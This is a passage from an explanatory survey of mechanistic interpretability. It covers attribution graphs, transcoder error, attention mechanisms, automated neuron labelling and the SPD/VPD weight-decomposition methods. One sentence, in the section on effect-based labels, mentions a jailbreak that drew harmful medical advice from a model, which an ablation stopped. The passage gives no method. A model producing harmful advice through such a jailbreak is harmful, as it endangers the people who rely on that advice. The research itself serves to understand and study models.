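Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default, but familiar names suppress them, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show them. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

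Other groups can now make attribution graphs of popular open-weight models with a library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025).

### Why errors compound

In a full replacement model, an error in the first layer changes the input to the second. The second layer's transcoder then receives an activation that the original model would not have produced and that the transcoder was not trained on. It adds its own error, and both errors pass to the third layer. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If each replacement preserved 95 per cent of what mattered and these fractions multiplied, 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent, would remain after the last one. At 98 per cent per layer, about 71 per cent would remain. Real errors do not combine so neatly, but the calculation shows why a small error in every layer can ruin the final prediction.

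Experiments on other models fit this account. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but lost accuracy when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behaved similarly.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse versions of the MLPs' own neurons, measuring both how well each method reconstructs each MLP's output and how closely the whole replacement model matches the original's predictions. The transcoders' reconstruction error was within the range of the neuron methods', but their replacement models made predictions that differed substantially more from the original's than those of any neuron version. Low error in each layer therefore does not guarantee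 that the replacement model's predictions will closely match the original's.

Error terms hide this problem but don't remove it, because they are correct only for the unaltered prompt. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, which fell over further layers, and their sizes diverged even more. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct activations better. The graphs did reasonably well on a different test. Across 20 prompts, the influence that a graph gave one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model.

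### Why attention is harder

Freezing attention patterns keeps a record of what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph correctly explains this with an arrow from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another.

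An attention head scores each earlier position using the activations at both ends, the position doing the reading and the position it might read from. If each activation is a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*u*ᵢ · *M* *v*ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Here *a*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the strength and direction of a latent at the reading position, *b*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are those of a latent at the other position, and *M* is a matrix belonging to the head. If each position has a hundred active latents, there are 10,000 pairs for just one head and two positions. How much the head attends to one position also depends on the scores of the others, so a full explanation has to cover why those positions received little attention.

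*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calculated these pairs and examined the largest. In the Sally example, one set of heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents inside these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

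The researchers had less success with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Attention heads selected the right option by attending to "correct answer" latents, and moving those latents to another option changed the model's choice. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs that came from other words.

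The method also has to identify which attention heads carried the influence each arrow represents. This is very difficult when latents are several layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, plus the option of staying in the residual stream, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes through five layers, even before counting routes that pass through other tokens. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers with a sparse equivalent, and separately tried adding SAEs to their outputs. In both cases, errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. This allowed them to explain attention, but the SAEs do not form a replacement model that computes with latents, and influence through the MLPs is no longer linear.

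### The distance from a decompiled network

Attribution graphs also fall short of Sharkey's recipe because each one applies to a single prompt. Its arrows depend on attention patterns and error terms, which change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call connections that hold for every input the "North Star" of circuit research, and acknowledge that their graphs do not provide them.

They did examine the fixed part of the connections, the dot products between decoder and encoder directions. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so even unrelated latents overlap somewhat. Of the positive connections above the 99.9999th percentile in size, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such connections probably never affect the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Giving more weight to latents that fire together removes many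 of them, but it can also hide real inhibition, since a latent that always silences another will never be active alongside it.

The fixed weights were much easier to read within a narrow domain such as two-digit addition, where the researchers could interpret most connections among the relevant latents. For instance, one latent responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it activates latents for sums ending in 5. Outside such domains, the researchers found the connections hard to understand.

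Sharkey's window for decompiled networks ended in October 2025. Work since then has replaced MLPs but not whole transformers. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and produced complete images without error terms, but kept the original attention layers. Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone and expect that cross-layer transcoders are not the best long-term way to describe models. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

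### Grouping latents into circuits

Sharkey's third objective was to group latents into larger units that are easier to describe. The Anthropic researchers needed such groups almost immediately. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents activate on "Digital", responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the first letter of "Digital" matters for this prompt, so the researchers combined the three latents into a "supernode". "Texas" and "say Austin" in the Dallas example are also supernodes.

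This simplifies the diagram and can also help reveal a mechanism that is spread across several latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and latents became more specialized as the transcoder grew. Anyone comparing individual latents could therefore mistake one general mechanism for several unrelated ones.

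The researchers grouped latents by hand, using whichever shared property mattered for the prompt. They also tried clustering latents automatically by decoder direction or by their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Hand grouping is slow and subjective, and the choice of groups strongly affects how convincing the account looks. Testing the groups with interventions, as in the Dallas example, provides some protection against this.

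Sharkey had proposed finding circuits with a meta-SAE, an SAE that takes the transcoder latents from all layers as its input. It would learn which latents tend to be active together, and each of its own latents would then represent a candidate circuit. Researchers could repeat the process to find groups of circuits. Leask and colleagues later trained meta-SAEs for a different purpose, which was to split single latents into smaller parts.

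Sharkey worried that a meta-SAE's input might be too wide to be practical. The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder has 30 million latents, so a meta-SAE with only 10,000 latents would need 300 billion decoder weights. Latents can also be active together without affecting each other, as "Paris" and "France" latents might be in a travel guide. Sharkey's version partly allows for this, because his transcoder latents represent interactions between features, but researchers would still have to intervene on a group of latents to find out whether it works as a unit.

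*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates more of the grouping that researchers do by hand. Its pipeline selects the most influential latents in an attribution graph, uses their activity across several prompts to help work out what they represent, and combines related ones into supernodes. It then measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through the grouped latents, and steers the model to see whether the expected answer appears. This makes grouping more repeatable, but the pipeline starts from the same kind of attribution graph, so it cannot recover anything hidden by error nodes or frozen attention.

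## Explaining the parts in words, automatically

Every attribution graph depends on someone labelling its latents. In the Dallas example, the researchers could not recognise a Texas group until they knew what its latents responded to. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has 30 million latents, too many to label by hand. Sharkey's fourth objective, deep description, was to have AI systems write the labels and to make the labels more informative.

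Sharkey holds that a complete description of a feature covers both what activates it and what it does. Some features are easiest to describe by their inputs, such as "Korean text", and others by their outputs, such as "say Austin". Features in the middle of a network may make sense only in terms of other features. He called the automatic labels of the time shallow because they linked each part to the model's input or output and left out everything in between.

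### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that much later work builds on. The team, at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, in three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads excerpts in which each token appears with the neuron's activation, and writes a short label. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
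2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the label and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score uses the correlation between the predictions and the activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together in exact proportion. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 10, 6 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 8, 8 and 0, the correlation is 0.94.

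The team labelled all 307,200 neurons. For 5,203 of them, or 1.7 per cent, the label accounted for more than half of the variance in the activations. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels, and when more capable models wrote the labels. Human labels were still better than GPT-4's.

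A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad label for a simple neuron or that the neuron is polysemantic, and the score does not show which. Researchers turned to SAE latents to avoid polysemantic units, though some went back to the GPT-2 XL neurons for a new audit in 2026.

Predicting a number for every token is also expensive. A cheaper test, called detection, only requires a judge model to identify which excerpts activate the latent. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama rate, labelling 30 million latents would cost $26,000. An AI company can afford that, so the quality of the labels is now a bigger problem than their price.

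### What a high score can hide

Researchers often give the explainer only the texts that activate a part most strongly. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on references to films, which make up one token in 1,000, and at strength 4 on legal terms, which make up ten in 1,000. The strongest examples are all about films, so the explainer writes "films". If the test uses only film references and tokens on which the neuron is silent, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1. On ordinary text the correlation is 0.62, and the label misses ten of every eleven tokens that activate the neuron.

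Detection has the same weakness if all its positive examples are strong. It can also give vague labels high scores, since "legal text" is enough to distinguish a Supreme Court citation from a random web page. Bills and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels more strictly. The researchers treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on every text that refers to a concept and on no others. For the best-scoring labels, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, where a true claim would score 1 on both. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they carried the labelled concepts through the model's computation.

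Better sampling would help with the missing activations, but not with the missing effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The same texts would activate it in both cases.

### The forward-backward procedure

Sharkey sketched a way to add this missing information. A forward loop moves from the input to the output, explaining each layer's features in terms of the features in every earlier layer. A backward loop moves from the output to the input, explaining each layer's features in terms of those in every later layer. An outer loop repeats both, using the descriptions from the previous round.

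Consider an image model with *L* = 3. Layer 0 is the image, layer 1 detects short curved edges, layer 2 detects longer curves, and layer 3 outputs "circle". The table follows one unit in layer 2:

| Step | Evidence | What it adds to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from layer 0 | Images that activate the unit | It fires on upward curves |
| Forward, from layer 1 | Its incoming weights | Upward edges excite it, and downward edges inhibit it |
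| Backward, from layer 3 | Its effect on the output | It provides evidence for the top of a circle |
| Second round | Better labels for layer 1 | The "edges" are pieces of curves |

The last row depends on how the backward loop changes the labels in layer 1. A unit there might start with the label "slightly bent edge". The backward loop shows that this unit supports upward curves and suppresses downward ones, so its label becomes "piece of an upward curve". The second round can use that label to improve the description of layer 2.

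The inhibition in the second row would be easy to miss from images alone, because the images that activate the layer 2 unit most strongly contain little of whatever inhibits it. Suppose the unit adds up the upward edges, subtracts the downward ones, and sets negative results to zero. An arch with one upward edge gives 1, while a wavy line with one edge of each kind gives 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who knew the unit only as an "upward curve" detector would expect it to fire on both.

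The example simplifies a real circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between early curve detectors and the more sophisticated ones in the next layer. At every point along its preferred curve, a later detector is excited by early detectors with a similar orientation and inhibited by those with the opposite orientation. Later layers use the curves to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

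Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building artificial curve neurons with hand-set weights. These neurons responded much like the real ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This is very strong evidence, because a misunderstanding of the circuit would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. The team had also examined images that activated the real neurons only weakly, such as edges and angles. *Curve Detectors* reports that responding to these images was a natural extension of the same algorithm, and that any unrelated second function would have to be rare.

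Sharkey considered this only an early step towards deep description. It explained curve detectors in terms of earlier curve detectors, but didn't go back and explain the earlier ones by what they helped to build. It also described only the units the researchers had chosen. Gorton (2024) later applied SAEs to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors missing from the family of neurons the earlier team had studied.

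Automating the full procedure would be much harder than labelling each part separately. One round compares *L*(*L* + 1) pairs of layers, counting both directions, which is 12 for the toy model and 2,352 for a model with *L* = 48. Each comparison may involve thousands or millions of features. A wrong label can also mislead the explainer about other parts, because each description is evidence for the next. The central step is explaining one feature in terms of others. Sharkey left this step largely undefined and expected a working procedure to look substantially different.

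### Labels based on effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe an automated system that covers both what activates a neuron and what it does to the output. For each prompt, the system calculates how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the scores of likely next tokens. The effect on a token's score is

neuron's activation × gradient of the token's score with respect to that activation.

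If the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the neuron adds about 1 to the token's score. The system groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and language models describe each group's causes and effects separately. Other models then try to predict the original numbers from each description, as in the 2023 method.

Tracing causes back to the input matters because the words near a strong activation often don't explain it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers.

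The system and a human expert each described eight groups of neurons that researchers had assembled for the Dallas question. On causes, the system's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real numbers, compared with 0.78 for the expert's. On effects, the system scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The system had an advantage, though, because it kept the best of 20 attempts at each description.

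The researchers also ablated groups the system had found by itself. The model normally answered "Austin" with 96.5 per cent probability, but without a group labelled "capital city first token" it answered "Texas", as the label would suggest. Ablating another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", stopped a jailbreak from producing harmful medical advice, but Arora and colleagues thought this group was responsible for following instructions in general. A label can therefore miss the function that matters in an intervention, even when it is based on effects.

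A language-model agent can instead choose its own experiments. MAIA, built at MIT in 2024 to study image models, generates and edits images to test hypotheses about what a unit detects. Its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. In the film example above, such an agent could discover that its first label was incomplete, but only if it chose to test legal texts.

### Annotating attribution graphs

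Attribution graphs provide much of the evidence that deep description needs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates both the labelling and the grouping of latents. GPT-5 mini describes each latent using the tokens it promotes or suppresses and five texts that activate it. It then groups the 50 most influential latents into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or remove supernodes.

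The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 latents, and about 60 cents for one with 585. Patel and colleagues compared it with human annotations of 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B. In both tests, a judge model received a description of a supernode. It then had to pick out the one latent that belonged to the supernode from ten latent descriptions, or the five texts that activated the supernode's latents from ten texts. The first two rows below show automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones:

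| Grouping | Correct latent | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, top 50 latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 latents | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups' lead in the first test may not mean much. The pipeline forms groups by comparing descriptions, so it should do well when the judge also compares descriptions. Human annotators may have good reasons to group latents that have different descriptions but play the same role in the graph. On the second test, which is fairer, the automatic and human groups did about equally well.

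Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about American states and half about countries. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others it missed the relevant latents, and in the last the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely. This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but the questions all followed a pattern that researchers already understood.

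The researchers then searched for something new in 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. An AI judge selected ten, and people found two of those interesting. In one, the sentence described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued it with "Fork". Latents for rivers were active although the sentence had not mentioned water. The model then went on to write "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, which researchers could test by suppressing those latents.

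The pipeline does not use the most valuable information in the graph, which is the latents' layers, their positions in the text and the connections between them. Its labels therefore remain shallow in Sharkey's sense. On arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about.

Other automated methods have similarly narrow support. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that people often fail to check automatic labels with interventions. An earlier version, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), reports medium confidence in its pipeline on short factual prompts, but low confidence that it would work without changes on long reasoning, adversarial prompts or larger models.

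### Whole models

No published system appears to have produced a deep description of a whole language model. Bills and colleagues labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but described each one separately and only by the text that activated it. Arora and colleagues' system describes causes and effects, but only for one set of prompts at a time, and Patel and colleagues' pipeline works on one graph at a time. Researchers have also labelled single weights in models trained to be sparse, which are easier to describe than ordinary ones.

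Sharkey's procedure also requires a decompiled network, which researchers do not yet have. The curve circuit may still be the closest thing to a deep description that anyone has tested thoroughly, and it covers only one family of neurons in an image classifier.

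## Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations

While other groups were trying to build a decompiled network out of latents, Sharkey and his colleagues began decomposing the weights. Latents describe the activations that pass through a network, but the weights determine how the network computes one feature from another. An SAE doesn't describe this computation, and a transcoder replaces it with a different one, usually in a much wider layer.

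*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study led by Sharkey, gives two practical reasons to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. A researcher who finds a fault in a transcoder's account of a model cannot easily tell which weights to change. The transcoder may also compute things that the original architecture could not, which makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. Decomposing the weights avoids this mismatch because any combination of the pieces is still a possible set of weights for the same architecture.

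### Four requirements

A weight matrix does not come with lines showing where to cut it. The number 7 is 3 + 4, but it is also 10 − 3, and a matrix with millions of entries offers endless choices of this kind. Researchers therefore need rules for what counts as a good piece, or parameter component. Bushnaq and colleagues use four:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. As few components as possible matter on any one input.
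3. The components that matter on an input are enough to produce the model's output, and they remain enough whichever of the other components are also present, in whole or in part.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth rule, the whole model could count as a single component. The third rule prevents a less obvious cheat. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, 3, and a dataset of three inputs. Someone could split that weight into three components of weight 3, each used for a different input, and a fourth of weight −6 that is used for none. These add up to 3, and each input needs only one component, but they are just a lookup table and would be no help with a fourth input. The third rule excludes them because adding a second component of weight 3 doubles the output.

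The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If 20 components explain the model's output on one text and another 30 explain its output on a second, all 50 together should still give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could build up from single texts to whole behaviours, and eventually to the whole model.

### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. It then ran the network again with only the top *k* components and trained them to reproduce the original output.

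This method worked on small artificial networks, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) described serious problems with it. Every component was as large as the network, so splitting a model with a million weights into a thousand components would take a billion numbers. Researchers had to choose *k* in advance, which nobody could do for a real model, and a slightly wrong choice spoiled the result. Gradients are also often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

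Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), appeared in June 2025. It breaks each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *U*_C*V*_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from the incoming activation along a direction *V* and writes along a direction *U*. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-one subcomponent of it can be described with only 1,536 numbers. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that use features in superposition. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into full components.

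SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a trained prediction. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts its causal importance, *g*, on the current input. A value of 1 means that removing any of the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that removing all or part of it would make no difference. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask,

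*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole. The loss is

error in the sum of the pieces + β₁ × output error with masks + β₂ × the same error with one layer masked at a time + β₃ × Σ|*g*|ᵖ.

The last term is the importance-minimality loss. Without it, the small networks could predict an importance of 1 for everything and never be wrong.

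### One training step

Suppose the model is a single matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and copies the second:

*W* = [2 0; 0 1]

Suppose also that training has already found the right two subcomponents, A = [2 0; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 0 1] (semicolons separate rows), but not their importances. The input is (1, 0), *p* is 1, β₁ is 1 and β₃ is 0.1. The example leaves out the layer-by-layer error because it adds nothing new when there is only one matrix.

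1. **Run the original model.** The output is (2, 0).
2. **Check the sum.** A + B equals *W*, so there is no error.
3. **Predict the importances.** The small networks give A 0.6 and B 0.3, which makes the penalty 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
4. **Draw the masks.** The random numbers are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the masks are 0.8 and 0.44.
5. **Run the masked model.** The output is (1.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.16.
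6. **Find the gradients.** Raising A's importance reduces the error at a rate of 0.8 and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.1, so it should go up. B has no effect on this input, so only the penalty acts on its importance, which should go down.
7. **Update.** The trainer adjusts the small networks and the subcomponents, but never the original model.

The error in step 5 also pushes A above 2 to make up for its mask. The first term of the loss penalizes this, because A and B would no longer add up to *W*.

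### What SPD got right on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions. SPD had 20 subcomponents available but used only five, one for each feature, and their directions matched the true ones almost exactly. Their lengths were within about 1 per cent of the true lengths, whereas APD's components were about 10 per cent too short.

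The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network. A transcoder could keep splitting this matrix into more latents, each more specialised. APD failed on this network, but SPD correctly used two subcomponents for the two dimensions and left the rest near zero.

Another toy network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD split the network's output matrix into 100 components, one per function, and APD's developers accepted this as correct until SPD found a single mechanism spanning all 50 neurons. SPD's answer seems better because it reproduces the network's computations more closely, but the revision shows that the "known" mechanisms in these tests were partly a matter of judgement. Bhagat and colleagues (2025) have also argued that this network probably doesn't compute in superposition, although researchers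 had supposed it did.

### Why random ablations are too lenient

The third rule covers every combination of ablations, but training can try only a few. Sampling them at random misses combinations in which many small effects add up.

Suppose we add 200 tiny subcomponents to A and B in the decomposition of the same matrix *W*. Each of the 200 reads the first input number and writes to the second output. Half have a weight of +0.05 and half have −0.05, so they cancel and the total is still *W*. Suppose also that on the input (1, 0), the small networks give all 200 an importance of 0 and correctly give A an importance of 1. The correct output is (2, 0).

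| The 200 tiny subcomponents | Second output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All present | 0 | 0 |
| All absent | 0 | 0 |
| Random masks | usually within 0.4 of zero | 0.04 on average |
| Positive ones present, negative ones absent | 5 | 25 |

Random masks barely reveal the problem, because the positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Training could remove the remaining error by giving all 200 pieces an importance of 1, but the penalty for that might well be larger than the error. An adversary reveals the problem much more clearly by starting with random masks and repeatedly changing them in whatever direction increases the error. If the second output starts slightly above zero, the adversary strengthens every positive piece and weakens every negative one until the error reaches 25.

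Bushnaq and colleagues added such an adversary to training in May 2026 and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, from the V in "adversarial"). Training then has to remove the cancelling pieces or count them as important. VPD also keeps the random masks. A leftover matrix holds whatever the subcomponents miss, so that together they always sum exactly to the original weights, and the adversary can ablate this matrix too.

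VPD's other main addition is a penalty that discourages one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. A rank-one piece can, for example, serve one purpose when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. If each job arises on 7 tokens in a batch, the importance penalty is the same whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two do one each, because there are 14 uses in either case. The added penalty multiplies each subcomponent's number of uses by log₂(1 + that number), which gives 14 × log₂ 15 ≈ 55 for one subcomponent with both jobs and 2 × 7 × log₂ 8 = 42 for two separate ones.

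### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 of those 9,972, or about 2 per cent, had some importance at each token.

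They tested how well the model predicts text when it uses different selections of subcomponents, always without the leftover matrix. The last column shows the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model, the same measure used in Greenblatt's bet.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
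| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row matters most for a short explanation, because it uses only the 205 or so subcomponents that are supposed to matter. The result is similar to the 10 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with an SAE at a single layer, whereas VPD replaces every layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison. Removing the "unimportant" subcomponents also raises the loss, so together they must be doing something useful.

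The adversary gives clearer evidence that removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents wrecks the model. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, it moved the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. This rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives 67.2.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms always interfere slightly, and a strong enough adversary can make that interference add up. Requiring complete robustness could therefore rule out sensible explanations. The researchers suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone would realistically perform, but admit that they don't have a fully satisfying answer.

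### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. At equal sparsity, VPD damaged the model's predictions less, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained on each layer's activations. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better. Its remaining advantage was that it still did reasonably well on objectives it had not trained on, while the transcoders tended to overfit to their own.

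To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a part and one that does not, and asked it to identify the one that does not. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. VPD reached these scores only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which otherwise made its scores much lower.

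The clearest difference was in splitting. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. In a separate series of runs, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, counting only those active at least once in a million tokens, whether it had half the usual number available or four times as many. Sparsity and accuracy changed little. VPD's count stays stable because of the third rule. If VPD split one mechanism into many specialised copies, some of the copies marked as unimportant would remain present under the masks and distort the output. This stability is an advantage over latents, although it does not mean that every run finds the same subcomponents.

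### Attention spread over several heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any others, so it can address what attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out, the reason a model attends to one word and not another. An attention layer applies a query matrix at the position doing the reading and a key matrix at each position it might read from. If *x* and *y* are the activations at the two positions, a head's score is

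score = Σ (*V*_q · *x*)(*U*_q · *U*_k)(*V*_k · *y*),

summed over all pairs of query and key subcomponents. The middle factor comes from the weights alone, apart from an adjustment for the distance between the positions. In the model's second layer, VPD found 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 pairs. Researchers can list them all and see which ones contribute to a given score.

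One pair of subcomponents accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. The pair has this effect in the layer's obvious candidate for a "previous token head" and in several other heads, although researchers often attribute this behaviour to a single head. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended strongly to them, while ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference.

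A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", as in "it is unlikely" or "there is a problem", because it has little effect unless one of two key subcomponents is active earlier in the text. One of these key subcomponents responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there". This mechanism is crude, since it often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

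These are some of the best explanations of attention that the agenda has produced, and the ablation is good evidence for the one about recent words. But they cover only a few behaviours, mostly in one layer of a very small model, and the researchers did not trace how later layers use the information that the "it" and "there" detectors move.

### How a neat circuit can mislead

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents. The strength of an arrow is the gradient of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's, multiplied by the earlier one's activation and importance.

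Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The researchers searched for the subcomponents responsible in two ways. The first search only required the chosen subcomponents to predict "her" on their own. The second also tested them with random and adversarial masks on the other subcomponents.

| Graph | "Her" from the chosen subcomponents alone | "Her" with adversarial masks on the rest |
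|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to understand. Four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two detect that a verb like "lost" may come before a pronoun. Ablating one of the four in the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The graph also works for "The lady lost". But it leaves out everything that suppresses other possible words, so it is more confident than the model it is meant to explain. The larger graph has the same fault and is not fully robust either, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

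They believe the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking parts of a network. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs by estimated influence instead of learned masks, so the criticism does not apply directly to their work. Even so, a small circuit that produces the right answer may not compute it the way the model does. Like the earlier attribution graphs, VPD's graphs each apply to a single prompt and cannot be run on their own to compute the output.

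### Editing the emoticons

Because subcomponents are pieces of the model's weights, researchers can edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They edited one of them to try to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

They kept the direction that the subcomponent reads and replaced the direction it writes with −α times the unit vector that raises the score of "o". The minus sign is needed because the subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. With α = 3 and a reading of −2, for example, the edit adds 6 units in the direction of "o". Elsewhere the reading is close to zero, so the edit should do little. The edit worked as intended, with some side effects on other text.

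The researchers compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix on examples. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby words less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the dataset as a whole more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers had picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed specific to them. The experiment shows that a person can change a model's behaviour predictably by rewriting one labelled piece of its weights, but not that this is the best way to do it. Manual edits may be more useful when good training examples are scarce.

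### Size, settings and separable mechanisms

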